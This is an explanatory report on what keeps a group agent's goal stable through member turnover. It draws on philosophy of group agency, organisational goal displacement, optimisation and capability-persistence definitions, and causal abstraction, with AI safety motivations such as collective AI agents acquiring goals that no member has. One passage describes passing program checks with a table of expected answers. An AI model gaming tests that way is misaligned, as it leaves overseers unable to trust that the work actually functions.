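# Robust and Fragile Collective Agents: What Keeps a Group's Goals in Place When Its Members Change or Fail

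## Group agents and the three things that can persist in them

A group agent, or collective agent, is a group whose joint behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as one agent with its own goals. Companies, churches, political parties, trade unions and states are the usual examples. Biologists describe ant colonies and beehives in much the same way, and some computer scientists now ask when a network of AI systems counts as a group agent. The members may be people, animals, cells, firms or AI agents. They act in their own right, and the outcome the group steers towards (its group goal) need not be the goal of any of them. A clerk in a shipping company may want only a salary and a pension while the company tries to win a larger share of the Atlantic trade.

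Members of a group die, resign, fall ill or change their minds, and others take their places. Organisation scholars call this turnover. Some groups pursue the same goal through decades of turnover. Others drift towards a different goal while keeping their name and offices, and a few break up when one person leaves. To tell which has happened in a given case, we need to know what makes a group an agent and which part of it has lasted.

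### What makes a group an agent

The philosopher Pettit (2023) begins *Five elements of group agency* with single agents. A sunflower turns to follow the sun, but nobody considers it an agent, because it copes with only one slight kind of variation, the angle of the light. By contrast, a robot that stands fallen bottles upright on a table registers the size, position and distance of each bottle and adjusts its movements to suit. Pettit calls this purposive flexibility, which means pursuing a goal across different circumstances, guided by some representation of those circumstances.

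Groups can act together without standing procedures for making plans. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. None of them can or will attempt the rescue alone, so they form a human chain and bring the child in. Nothing about the group itself determines what it would have done if it had had a life raft, or if the strangers had been out hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. One can only guess what plan such helpful individuals would have come up with. A company, church or club has standing procedures for making plans, so there is a fact, if a somewhat vague one, about how it would respond to a situation it has never met.

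Borrowing a term from decision theory, Pettit says that a group agent has a kinematics, a settled way of updating its beliefs and intentions as things change. This updating has to work "robustly over changes in or of its personnel", so some resistance to turnover is part of the definition of a group agent. A company that folds after a week still qualifies if it would have adjusted had it survived. Pettit requires flexibility only within the range of situations for which the group has equipped itself, so a group that fails outside that range may still have been an agent.

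His other four elements explain how human beings, rather than insects, do this. Members have to acquiesce: they play the parts the group requires of them and accept that others will play theirs. They must do so intentionally, at least in the weak sense of foreseeing what their actions contribute to, but not necessarily voluntarily. A worker who took the job to avoid starvation is as much a member as the founder. Members acquiesce in a voice that determines what the group wants and thinks. Thomas Hobbes described the simplest arrangement, in which a single spokesperson's statements establish the group's attitudes rather than merely report them. Few groups work this way, and Pettit concedes that a dictator with obedient followers looks more like one powerful individual than like a group agent. Most groups have to form their voice through votes, committees and rules, with some check on consistency,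 because majority decisions on connected questions can contradict one another.

The last element, a capacity for commitment, follows from the others. A person who fails to act on a professed intention can say "I misread my own mind", but a company cannot, because it formed the intention by announcing it. A company can also pledge to act, giving up in advance the excuse that it changed its mind, when the reward for being trustworthy is large enough to keep the intention in place. The directors who made the pledge may have retired by the time it falls due, so it has value only if their successors speak for the same group.

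Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give a much thinner account in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They treat the group as a black box and ascribe agency to it when viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. Members don't have to go along with anything or speak for anyone. Their examples include a leaderless school of fish evading a predator and a market whose buyers and sellers want different things. They want such an undemanding test for the sake of AI safety, since several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of them has separately.

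If any goal is allowed, any component of a system can be described as an agent. A rock, for example, behaves exactly as a perfectly rational agent would if that agent were indifferent between all outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues recognise that such a description avoids false predictions only by making no real predictions. They therefore call something a "non-trivial" agent only if its behaviour would differ in different circumstances. They also add a formal test for when a simple model of the group as one agent gives the same results as a detailed model of its members.

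The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Shussett, in *Group Agency*, an encyclopedia survey of the field, points out that Pettit and his frequent co-author Christian List also judge agency by how a thing interacts with its surroundings, not by what it is made of. We can then use prediction to define agency for both ants and companies, and use acquiescence and voice to explain how people come to meet that definition.

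Four cases show the difference between a group agent and a mere collection of people. In the first, which comes from the philosopher John Searle, rain starts in a park and everyone runs to the gazebo. On one natural reading, given in an essay for Minds Online, saying that the people wanted to stay dry only summarizes what each of them wanted. An observer who already knows what each runner wanted learns nothing more by attributing a wish to the crowd, so this crowd is not an agent.

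An improvising jazz quartet is a harder case. Jørgensen and colleagues use the jazz ensemble as an intuitive example of collective agency without hierarchy. The players have no conductor, but each adjusts to the others, and a listener who treats the quartet as one musician trying to finish a tune can predict much of what follows when the drummer slows down. This doesn't help predict what the four will do if the club cancels the booking, because nothing in the improvisation determines that. In this respect they are like the strangers on the beach, and unlike a band with a name, a manager and a schedule of bookings.

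An ant colony has a long reach, though no ant is in charge. The colony maintains itself through changes in nesting sites, in the kind and distance of food, and in the enemies it faces, while each ant follows a more or less mechanical programme without discretion. Pettit accepts colonies as group agents but doubts that people could ever form one that way, because people believe others can hold them responsible for whatever they contribute to a group's purpose. He offers this as an assumption, and markets are slight evidence against it, since traders answer for each bargain without any idea of what their bargains add up to. A company's reach is at least as long as a colony's, but it depends on members who know that they are filling roles. A role is a position with duties and powers that different people can hold in turn. Because a company consists largely of roles, it can replace its entire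 staff over forty years and look much the same from outside.

### Why a group is not a set

Philosophers have long asked whether a company is really the same company after forty years. Part of the answer is that a group is not simply the set of its members. Changing any member of a set gives a different set, but a group can survive the change. When Amy Coney Barrett took Ruth Bader Ginsburg's seat in 2020, the set of nine justices changed, yet hardly anyone would say that the United States had acquired a new Supreme Court. Two groups can also have the same members. If the same five neighbours form both the school board and the chess club, closing the club leaves the board as it was.

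Some collections of people do behave like sets, or nearly so. Shussett reports that the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen distinguishes three kinds of group. Members of an aggregative group merely share some property. Members of a plural group are bound by a joint commitment, as when two friends agree to go for a walk. A corporate group has a structure and a way of making decisions, and it keeps its identity when its members change. List and Pettit similarly distinguish groups from mere collections. Almost all the interesting questions about turnover concern corporate groups.

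Even for these groups, some philosophers hold that a group persists only if it keeps the same members. *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change* (Lasagni 2022) sets out the dispute. In the simplest version of the view, a journal's editorial board becomes a different board when one editor retires and another takes the chair. That is hard to believe, and defenders of the view have refined it. Nikk Effingham treats a group as a set of pairs, each of which joins a moment in time to the people who belong at that moment. The people may differ from one pair to the next, but the complete set of pairs never changes. Isaac Wilhelm treats a group as made up of momentary stages, each with fixed members, and explains persistence by how the stages correspond. Both accounts allow for turnover, but they don't help much in working out whether a group will survive next year's departures,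 because something outside the set has to settle who belongs in next year's pair.

The rival view is that a group persists through its structure, the network of relations that connects its positions and gives each its role. On this view, a baseball team persists as long as people fill roles such as pitcher and catcher and stand in the right relations to each other, whoever they are. This fits the editorial board and the Supreme Court well, but seems to fail for other groups. Critics object that it makes members irrelevant and structure rigid.

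Lasagni thinks that a believer in structure can answer both charges, and that answer shows why neither simple view is enough. Musicians have joined and left the band Florence and the Machine since it formed in 2007 (the drummer left in 2018), and fans still treat it as the same band, but they would not if Florence Welch left. Following the metaphysician Katherine Ritchie, Lasagni argues that a structure can restrict who may fill a position, and in the limiting case a position requires one particular person. This band's structure makes sameness of members matter at one position, while the Beatles may have had four such positions.

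Lasagni's other example, which she qualifies with "perhaps", is more doubtful. It is the Italian party Forza Italia and its founder, Silvio Berlusconi. Berlusconi died in June 2023, the year after her article appeared online, and the party carried on under Antonio Tajani. Either the position of leader never required Berlusconi, or a new party now uses the old one's name. The first description seems more natural, but few observers would have given it with confidence in 2022. It is often unclear which members a group's structure requires until the group loses them.

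Lasagni addresses rigidity by looking at the structure's grounds, the social facts that make it what it is, such as charters, contracts, habits, beliefs and agreements. Suppose a prize committee switches from majority voting to unanimity. If its charter allows either procedure, or leaves the choice to the members, the committee changes but persists. If the charter rules out unanimity, then on Lasagni's account the body that requires unanimity afterwards is numerically a different committee. If the charter doesn't cover a change, such as electing a spokesperson, the group survives it as long as no other ground conflicts with it, such as an outside authority that controls appointments. The Italian Parliament survived a cut from 945 members to 600 because the reform and its procedure were compatible with the constitution.

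Lasagni's account is weakest in its verdict on the disobedient committee. Lasagni remarks that the forbidden switch would probably bring sanctions, but if breaking the charter ended the old committee, the offender no longer exists to be sanctioned. A lawyer would more naturally say that the same committee had exceeded its powers. One of Lasagni's own reasons for caring about identity is to hold groups responsible for their past actions, and that is a reason to agree with the lawyer.

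She leaves two problems open, and both arise whenever people try to forecast a group's future. The first is how to identify the grounds, since some are documents but many are unwritten habits and expectations, including those of outsiders such as a band's fans. The second is that the grounds change. Members can amend a statute by an agreed procedure, but the beliefs and practices that sustain a family shift slowly, without anyone deciding to change them, and it is unclear when the group they supported has ceased to exist.

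Company law settles most of this by rule. Under perpetual succession, a corporation continues to exist despite the death, bankruptcy or insanity of any member, the departure of an owner or the transfer of its shares, and it ends only when someone winds it up. The law treats the company as a person separate from its owners, with no fixed term to its life. This is very convenient for creditors and customers, but it guarantees very little, because a company can lie dormant for years with no staff, trade or plans and remain the same company on the register.

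### Existence, abilities and goal

The dormant company still exists, but it can do nothing and pursues no goal. Talk of a group "surviving" conflates three things: its existence (however that is best understood), its abilities (what it can get done with its money, skills, routines and contacts), and its goal. Each can last without the others, and there are well-documented historical examples.

The March of Dimes began in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. Franklin Roosevelt, whom polio had left unable to walk unaided, founded it to fight that one disease. Its president, Basil O'Connor, immediately began building a network of local chapters to raise money and deliver aid. By the early 1950s, according to the March of Dimes' own history, there were 3,100 chapters, run almost entirely by volunteers. This network gave the Foundation an exceptional ability to raise money.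 PBS notes that by 1954 it took in nearly half of all donations to American health charities, although polio threatened public health less than tuberculosis, heart disease or cancer did. That year, 1.8 million schoolchildren took part in the trial of Jonas Salk's vaccine, which the Foundation's grants had supported. The government licensed the vaccine on 12 April 1955, and within years there were only a handful of polio cases.

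The polio vaccine's success left the Foundation with thousands of volunteer chapters and no disease left to fight. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* presents what would become of the volunteers' energy and devotion as the question this success forced on the Foundation. David Sills, a researcher at Columbia University, studied those volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957), before the question had been publicly settled. On 22 July 1958, O'Connor announced that the Foundation would now work to prevent birth defects. The March of Dimes history adds that he had been preparing the move for five years, so he began before the vaccine went to trial. The Foundation's fundraising operation turned to the new work, and from 1970 its chapters were holding sponsored walks that were as popular as the old polio drives. Premature birth joined the formal mission in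 2005.

Sociologists call it goal displacement when another goal replaces a group's original one and the group survives. (Some use the term only for groups that abandon an unmet goal, and call cases like polio goal succession. Here it covers both.) The useful description of a group's goal is the one that predicts its conduct. Someone who in 1950 had expected the Foundation to spend its money wherever children were sickest would have been wrong about nearly everything it did, so its goal then is better described as fighting polio than as improving children's health. A sceptic could still say that the goal was children's health all along, and the Foundation's history leans towards that view when it describes the work on birth defects as continuing a focus on disabilities of infancy and childhood. This is the rock problem again, because under a broad enough description no group ever changes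 its goal.

The Foundation moved on after polio was beaten, but in more troubling cases a group gives up an unmet goal to protect itself. The classic study is Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to develop a poor river basin. Selznick described a process he called cooptation, in which an organisation averts a threat by taking outside interests into its own policy-making. The TVA needed local support, so it handed its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and, through them, to the established farm lobby. It gained that support, but in Selznick's account it then sided with these allies against other New Deal agencies and retreated from its own policy of keeping wide strips of reservoir shore in public hands. In *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (2000), a talk marking the book's fiftieth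 anniversary, Selznick still warned that cooptation can compromise too many of an organisation's positive goals.

Later work complicates Selznick's account of the TVA. SUNY Press' *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis, emphasizes conflict, policy networks and "ruthless domination" in the agency's early years rather than gradual accommodation. The TVA also may not have had a single original goal that could later be displaced. Its founding act gave three directors equal executive authority, and Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* judges that Roosevelt himself almost certainly had no clear idea of how they were to run it. The agency's own statements can't settle the question. David Lilienthal, one of the three, celebrated the TVA in his book *Democracy on the March*, but Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* finds that he presented its self-serving compromises as visionary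 ideals. Still, the agency survived and grew from a wartime munitions plant into the largest electric utility in the country, while people who had watched it closely disagreed about what it was for.

Robert Michels had found something similar in political parties a generation earlier. His *Political Parties* (1911) dealt mainly with the German Social Democrats, who professed both democracy and revolution. He argued that a mass party needs organisation, and therefore full-time officials who know the rules, hold the funds and edit the newspapers. Ordinary members come to depend on these officials and can hardly remove them. The officials depend on the party for their living, and a failed revolution would give the state an excuse to crush it. So they grow cautious, and the party's survival, once a means to socialism, becomes its goal. Michels called the rule of the few in every organisation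 an iron law, but his claim has held up much better as a description of a pressure than as a law. In the 1950s, Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues documented an exception, an American printers' union in which two internal parties regularly replaced each other in office.

The pressure may displace a group's goals only partly. In *Community Support and Goal Displacement in a Poor Peoples' Cooperative Farm*, Finney and McGranahan (1972) describe a farm whose working goals were only partly displaced, and they present the change as an adaptation to uncertain surroundings. A group can continue to pursue its founding goals in part for a long time.

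A goal can also outlive the organisation that pursued it. The National Charter Association was formed in 1840 to win the vote and five other parliamentary reforms for British working men. It had petered out by about 1860, having achieved only one of its six demands, the end of the property qualification for members of Parliament. Many former Chartists joined the Reform League a few years later, others campaigned independently, and by 1918 Parliament had enacted five of the six demands. It is debatable whether any group agent existed between the Association's collapse and the League's rise. For a while there may have been only people who still wanted the same things.

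This report is about whether a group's goal persists. The group's existence and abilities matter as means to that goal. Collecting the dimes that paid for the fight against polio, for example, took 3,100 chapters. But preserving the group and its abilities can also conflict with the goal, as it did in the party Michels described, where officials protected the organisation by postponing the revolution.

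## What makes collective agency robust or fragile

Suppose an army has orders to hold a river crossing, and a shell kills its general. The second-in-command takes over under the regulations, and by evening the army is defending the crossing much as before. A week later its radios fail. The brigades are as willing as ever, but each has to guess what the others are doing. It takes two days for runners to set up a chain of messages, and until then nobody could predict the brigades' movements by treating them as one agent. Then the army stops being paid. Command and communications still work, but after three months the soldiers are bargaining with their officers, and after six they leave the crossing to loot the nearest town for the pay they are owed.

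Unpaid Spanish soldiers did much the same in the Netherlands in 1576, when they mutinied and sacked Antwerp, a city that belonged to their own king. The mutineers had elected leaders, so an observer could still predict much of their behavior by treating them as one agent. Its goal was now to get money rather than to put down a revolt.

Whether the army at the crossing is robust depends on what it has to withstand and how quickly it has to recover. Robustness is a relation between four things: a group, a goal, a class of disturbances (changes that test the group, such as removing, replacing or corrupting members) and an allowance of time or work for recovery. A group agent is robust if it goes back to pursuing the same goal, within the allowance, after every disturbance in the class. It is fragile if even one disturbance in the class makes it lose its goal or stop acting as one agent.

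Given a week to recover, the army is robust to losing its general or its radios, but fragile to losing its pay. If the enemy will attack within a day, the army doesn't have a week to recover, so it is fragile to losing its radios as well. Adding disturbances to the class can only make robustness harder to achieve, and extending the time allowed for recovery can only make it easier. Sometimes neither of two groups is more robust than the other. A guerrilla band with no radios or payroll can't lose either, but it may dissolve when its leader dies, whereas the army can recover from losing its general if it has a week.

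De Florio (2014), in *Quality Indicators for Collective Systems Resilience*, argues that resilience, which is closely related to robustness, is never absolute. He writes that it makes little sense to call a man more resilient than a dog, because a dog can hear an ultrasonic warning and escape a danger that the man doesn't notice. He also argues that a resilient system must both adapt to change and keep its characteristic traits while it adapts. A computer that must answer by a deadline fails if it crashes, but it also fails if it keeps running and answers late, because it is then no longer the kind of system it was. A group that survives by giving up its goal fails for the same reason.

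### Returning to a target

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* suggests one way to check that a group has "gone back to" its goal. It defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. A configuration is an arrangement of all the system's parts. To apply the definition, an observer draws a boundary round everything involved, including what does the work and what it works on, and identifies the target set and the basin. The observer then disturbs the system to see whether it still moves towards the target set.

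Flint's smallest example is a program that finds the square root of two. The program stores an estimate, x, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero only when x² equals two. If the estimate starts at 1, it climbs to about 1.41421. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program still arrives at the same number, a little later. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if their data were changed in this way.

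The program does not reach its target from every first estimate, although Flint writes that the estimate can be any number. If someone overwrites the estimate with −1, the program settles on −1.41421, the other number whose square is two. If someone overwrites it with 100, then with the step size in Flint's code each correction overshoots by more than the last, until the numbers become too large for the computer to handle. After the same kind of interference, then, the program can return to its target, settle on a different one, or break down. Groups also do all three, and settling on a different target is the hardest to notice from outside because everything still seems to work.

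His example closest to a group agent is a team building a house. He imagines the builders in a sealed chamber with food, beds, power, materials, a blueprint and suitable incentives. If someone comes in at night and removes a wall, the builders replace it the next day. The target set contains the arrangements in which the house matches the blueprint. The basin contains every arrangement of materials and living builders from which they can still finish it. If the materials are beyond repair or the builders are dead, the system is outside the basin and the house will not be finished.

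Staying the same isn't enough to make a group robust. Flint uses an example from the AI researcher Daniel Filan, in which a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but nothing brings back water that gets out. Similarly, if a club has had the same ten members and the same purpose for thirty years, its record is no evidence that it is robust to turnover, because its members have never changed.

A disturbance can affect what the team is working on, as removing a wall does, or the team itself, as turnover does. Flint calls a system dualistic when an observer can separate the part that optimises from the part it acts on. He suggests that these systems may cope well with interference to the part being acted on and badly with interference to the part that optimises. For example, a ball in a valley rolls to the bottom unless a barrier stops it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift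 it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together are robust to more disturbances than the ball alone. But the robot also adds weaknesses. A single wrong bit in a critical part of its code can disable it, and a reversed sign can make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

Flint calls that last possibility retargetability, meaning that a tiny change leaves the system optimising as strongly as before but towards a different target. He treats a tree as an intermediate case because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once. The house-builders look highly retargetable. Replacing a bricklayer probably would not change what they build, but replacing a page of the blueprint would make them build a different house, and they would repair that one just as patiently. A group's skill in overcoming obstacles is therefore poor evidence that its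 goal is secure, and a capable, obedient organisation may be the easiest kind to turn to another purpose.

The definition fits some group goals badly. A shipping company that wants a larger share of the Atlantic trade has no finished state to reach, only better and worse ones. Flint runs into the same difficulty with a man trying to make money, and accepts that the man's targets form a continuous gradient with no upper end. A ranking of outcomes would suit both cases better than a target set. The definition also doesn't account for how long recovery takes. Without a deadline, a team that replaces the wall overnight and one that takes ten years both count as returning to the target.

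### Recovering within a budget

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, makes the cost of recovery part of the definition. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, studies how much work a system needs to do something, where work might mean steps of computation. He defines what it is for a capability to persist. One first fixes a task, the standard to reach, a budget of work for each attempt and a class of disturbances. The capability persists if there is a set of states, including the present one, for which two things hold:

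1. From every state in the set, and from every state that a disturbance in the class can turn it into, the system can perform the task within the budget.
2. Each such run leaves the system in a state that again belongs to the set.

A group that used up its only reserve to get through one member's departure would fail at the next. If every run ends inside the set, however, the system can handle each later disturbance as well as it handled the first.

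He illustrates this with a system that has to produce a stored k-bit word on request. It keeps one copy in shared storage and another in the memory of its current participant. With both copies in place, producing the word takes k + c units of work, where c is a fixed overhead. If one copy is missing, the system first restores it from the other, which adds k units, for a total of 2k + c. If both are missing, it fails. Turnover removes the participant's copy because the newcomer arrives with a blank memory, and deletion removes the shared copy.

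Let k be 100 and c be 10. With a budget of 210 units for each run, the capability persists through any number of turnovers and deletions in any order, and the set that the definition requires contains only the state with both copies in place. With a budget of 150, the system answers every request until the participant leaves or someone deletes the shared copy, and after that it can't answer any. Someone who watched the system only while there were no departures or deletions, when each answer takes 110 units, couldn't tell the two budgets apart and would see no use for the extra 60 units.

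Sunehag also describes a procedure that uses fewer resources, in which the system reads out the shared copy after turnover and never teaches the word to the newcomer. This takes only 110 units however often the participant changes, and it preserves the capability against turnover alone. But if someone then deletes the shared copy, nothing is left to restore it from. An office that relies on its files and never trains its new staff runs a similar risk. It can withstand turnover, but not turnover followed by a fire that destroys the files, and the training seems less necessary with each year that passes without a fire.

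The guarantee also depends on how quickly disturbances follow one another, because the definition assumes that the system completes a run between them. If turnover and deletion happen together, both copies are lost. Anyone who expects this has to list the double loss as a separate disturbance, and the capability doesn't persist on any budget against a class of disturbances that includes it. The army may have the same problem if its general and his deputy travel in one car. Replacing several members at once can also require finding out who can fill which role, and Sunehag counts that work separately.

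Sunehag's definition concerns capabilities and doesn't extend to goals. A group can keep a capability while its goal changes, as the March of Dimes did when it changed its goal but kept its ability to raise money. To apply the definition to goals, one would have to replace "performs the task" with "acts as a group with this goal would act" and find a way to test whether a group meets that condition.

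Sunehag, writing about tests in general, calls a test sound if everything that passes it meets the intended goal. His example of an unsound test is a set of checks on a computer program that a programmer can pass with a table of the expected answers, even though the program fails on other inputs. Money raised is likewise an unsound test of a charity's devotion to sick children, because a charity can raise money without being devoted to them. The test also has to stay fixed through the disturbance, because a group that changes its goal will often change its annual targets to match and then pass every test it sets itself.

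### Acting as one agent

The army without radios still had its soldiers, officers and orders, but for two days it lost its unity as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give a test for such unity that uses causal models. These models specify how each part of a system depends on the others, so they can be used to work out what would happen if somebody changed a part. The test compares a detailed model of the members with a simple model in which one rational agent takes their place.

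The simple model is a valid causal abstraction of the detailed one if it gives the same answers about corresponding changes. Comparing them requires two translations. One, written τ, turns the values of the detailed variables V into values of the simple variables V\*. The other, written ω, turns a change y in the detailed model into a change in the simple one. One can then reach a prediction by two routes: make the change in the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the change and apply it in the simple model. The abstraction is valid if both routes give the same probabilities for every change that the translation covers:

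P(τ(V) after y) = P(V\* after ω(y))

Changing nothing counts as one of these changes, so the models also have to agree when everyone leaves the system alone.

The simple model must also contain an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues represent each decision rule as a variable, so that a rule can respond to how the rest of the system works. On their main account, a rule belongs to a rational agent if, in every context, no other rule would score higher on the agent's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

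Jørgensen and colleagues use an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards, as an example of a group with a goal that no member has. The critic aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses whichever action the critic rates highest. Neither part aims at the reward itself. Yet if someone changes which actions lead to reward, the critic's predictions change and the actor's choice follows, just as if a single agent were seeking the reward. For a version with one decision, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that modeling the system as a single reward-seeking agent is a valid abstraction.

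The proof covers changes to the action, the surroundings and the rewards, but not changes to the critic, which has no counterpart in the simple model. If someone corrupts the critic, the actor will pursue whatever the critic now rates highest. Like robustness, the validity of an abstraction therefore depends on which changes are considered, and a group can look like a perfect agent under every change that doesn't alter its members.

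Two agents that share a goal may still not act as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give a small game in which two players have the same utility function. If both choose 1, they score two; if both choose 0, they score one; if they differ, they score nothing. A single agent making both choices would pick 1 and 1, but two separate players can get stuck at 0 and 0 because neither gains by switching alone. The single-agent model then gives the wrong answer. If each player instead expects the other to adapt to its choice, both pick 1 and can be treated as a single agent. A group that recruits only people who share its goal could therefore still stop acting as a single agent if the newcomers have different expectations of their colleagues.

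Jørgensen and colleagues also prove, in their Proposition 16, that under two assumptions a group is not a non-trivial agent if all the members who make it up have fixed rules. A member has a fixed rule if it would respond to what it observes in the same way however the rest of the system worked. For example, a clerk who stamps every signed form has a fixed rule if he would go on stamping after the forms had stopped serving any purpose. The proof assumes that the simple model preserves every distinction in the information the group acts on, and that every change one can make in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one. Under these conditions, the group's rule for acting would be the same in all circumstances, so the group doesn't count as a non-trivial agent.

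The proof compares any two sets of circumstances in the simple model, each of which corresponds to some change in the detailed model. Because the members follow fixed rules, they respond to a given observation in the same way under both changes. The translation does not merge any of their observations, so the group in the simple model also responds in the same way under both sets of circumstances. The group therefore does not adapt to any circumstances in the simple model.

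The proposition suggests how a group could lose its agency through turnover. If an organisation replaces people who adapt their methods to circumstances with people who only follow the manual, it may look the same on an ordinary day but no longer adapt when circumstances change. The proposition doesn't settle whether an ant colony is an agent, even though each ant follows a more or less mechanical programme. A simple model of a colony usually leaves out much of what the ants sense, and the proposition then doesn't apply.

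Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total to measure how close a group comes to being one agent. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. The first term is the citizen's gain from pollution, and the other two are losses. The researchers then lowered a for many citizens by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium, in which no voter could do better by acting differently while the others stayed the same.

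The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to predict how changes in citizens' preferences would change the preferences of these five agents. On 500 further cases, they compared its predictions with a baseline that ignored the changes. They tested three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under random dictator, each country follows the preferences of one citizen picked by lottery.

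| Voting rule | Error when each country is one agent | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result is the least surprising because the sum of the citizens' utility functions has exactly the form that the simple model assumes. The abstraction is therefore exact by construction, and the small remaining error comes from the learned translation. Median voting has no such guarantee, so its 88.6% is more informative. Jørgensen and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, and they chose simplicity over realism.

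The simulation provides very limited evidence about turnover because the same countries and citizens remain throughout. Only the citizens' preferences change, and the countries' goals change with them. When a tax reduces the citizens' appetite for pollution, the translation gives the country a smaller appetite too, and an accurate prediction means that the country now acts as one agent with this new goal. The median-voting result therefore suggests that a group can remain one agent while its members change their minds. A robust group must also keep the same goal, and the result doesn't suggest that it does.

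The random dictator comes closest to turnover, since each lottery may put a different citizen in charge. Once a dictator is in place, the country behaves exactly like an agent with that dictator's preferences. The predictions fail because the model has no information about who won the lottery. Some groups may likewise be coherent under any one leader but change unpredictably when the leader is replaced.

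A direct test would keep the voting rule, replace the citizens a few at a time, and check whether each country's utility function stayed the same. In the largest simulated country, with 412 citizens, a few newcomers with the same range of preferences should hardly move the median. If the newcomers wanted something systematically different, the median would shift toward their preferences, and the country could become an equally coherent agent with a different goal.

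Some experiments with AI agents replace or restart members, though they concern abilities rather than goals. In *Relic* (2026), replacing a member erases its private memory, workspace, commitments and accumulated experience. The experimenters then recreate its role, and shared work can carry over. In *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), experimenters killed agents mid-task in a simulated world and reconnected them as fresh sessions ten game-minutes later. The agents carried on from records kept by the world's central institution, and the paper concludes that "continuity of agency did not require continuity of the private process". As with the stored word, but on a larger scale, a shared copy restored the private one. But a fresh session presumably has the same dispositions as the session it replaces, while a new employee may want something else. These experiments therefore test the loss of memory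 much more severely than a change in what members want.

### Empty goals and outside help

A group can pass any of these tests too easily if its goal rules out almost nothing. Imagine an institute whose charter commits it to human flourishing. Over fifty years it has paid for hospitals, then opera, then lobbying, and its directors can defend each as faithful to the charter. If no conduct would count as abandoning the goal, the institute would pass every test of robustness whatever it did. Flint considers a similar case, the universe as a whole, which tends towards maximum disorder. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is already close to maximum disorder, so the target set fills nearly the whole basin. He concludes that the universe is not an optimising system, or is at best an extremely weak one. By the same reasoning, a goal that a group could hardly miss by acting at random cannot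 be used to judge the group's robustness.

The opposite trick is to make the goal so specific that it fits whatever happened. *Defining optimization*, which discusses hard cases for such definitions, notes that any system could be said to optimise for the exact outcome it produced. It says a good definition should clear this up, though it doesn't consider the challenge serious. For groups, a simple precaution is to state the goal before the disturbance. If a historian infers a party's "real" aim from what it did after its founder's death, those same actions can't show that the party stayed true to that aim.

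A constant utility function gives every outcome the same score, so any behaviour maximises it. A rock can therefore be said to have this "goal", and so can any group, both before and after a disturbance. Requiring an agent to be non-trivial excludes the rock, because its behaviour never varies, but fails to exclude a crowd that scatters one way in the rain and another way in the sun. The crowd's behaviour varies, and each way of scattering scores as well as any other, so the crowd meets the formal definition of a non-trivial agent even though its goal rules nothing out.

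The utility function must also rule out some of the things that the group could have done. The voting simulation shows how to apply this standard by comparing the one-agent model's predictions with those of a baseline. Ascribing a goal to a group is useful only if it predicts the group's conduct better than assuming that nothing will change.

When a group recovers with outside help, whether it counts as robust depends on where one draws its boundary. Suppose the government finds the money to pay the soldiers, and they march back to the crossing. The army alone was fragile to the loss of its pay, but the army and the treasury together were robust to it, if recovery may take six months or so. Either boundary works as long as it stays the same throughout. It would be inconsistent, for instance, to leave the treasury out when counting the costs of recovery and include it when claiming the success.

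Every group depends on its surroundings to some extent. Flint puts food and a power source inside the builders' chamber, and suggests that one could also assume an outside supply and judge the system on that condition. Ordinary supplies can therefore count as standing conditions, to be stated when describing the disturbances. For example, the builders are robust to the loss of a wall as long as the food lasts. But a group is not robust on its own if it needs a rescue that arrives only because the group has failed.

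The kind of help a group receives also matters. In the stored-word example, Sunehag allows no fresh information to enter, so the system has to restore the word from its own copy. If an outsider could recite the word, a system that had lost both copies could also pass, and its success would show only that the outsider remembered. A group that receives money or food can still act on its own goal. But if the government had sent officers to explain to the soldiers which crossing they had been defending and why, the government rather than the army would have kept the goal.

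## Processes that survive every change of participant

A traffic jam that forms at eight in the morning can still be there at nine, after every car originally in it has left, because new cars join at the back about as fast as others leave at the front. Few companies could survive such rapid turnover, but the jam has no goal to maintain. If the police open another lane, the jam disappears, and nobody does anything to form it again further down the road.

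A pattern is therefore not an agent merely because it outlasts its participants. It is harder to judge whether markets, arms races and wars are agents, because they too persist as people and firms come and go, and they often seem to be moving toward a particular outcome. The AI researcher Andrew Critch called such patterns "robust agent-agnostic processes" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). These processes tend to play out in the same way whichever agents carry out their steps.

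Critch's opening example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of the walkers, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. The people in front choose the path and the others follow, but who is in front may change. Critch adds that if you want to keep one person away from the restaurant, it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going.

### The production web

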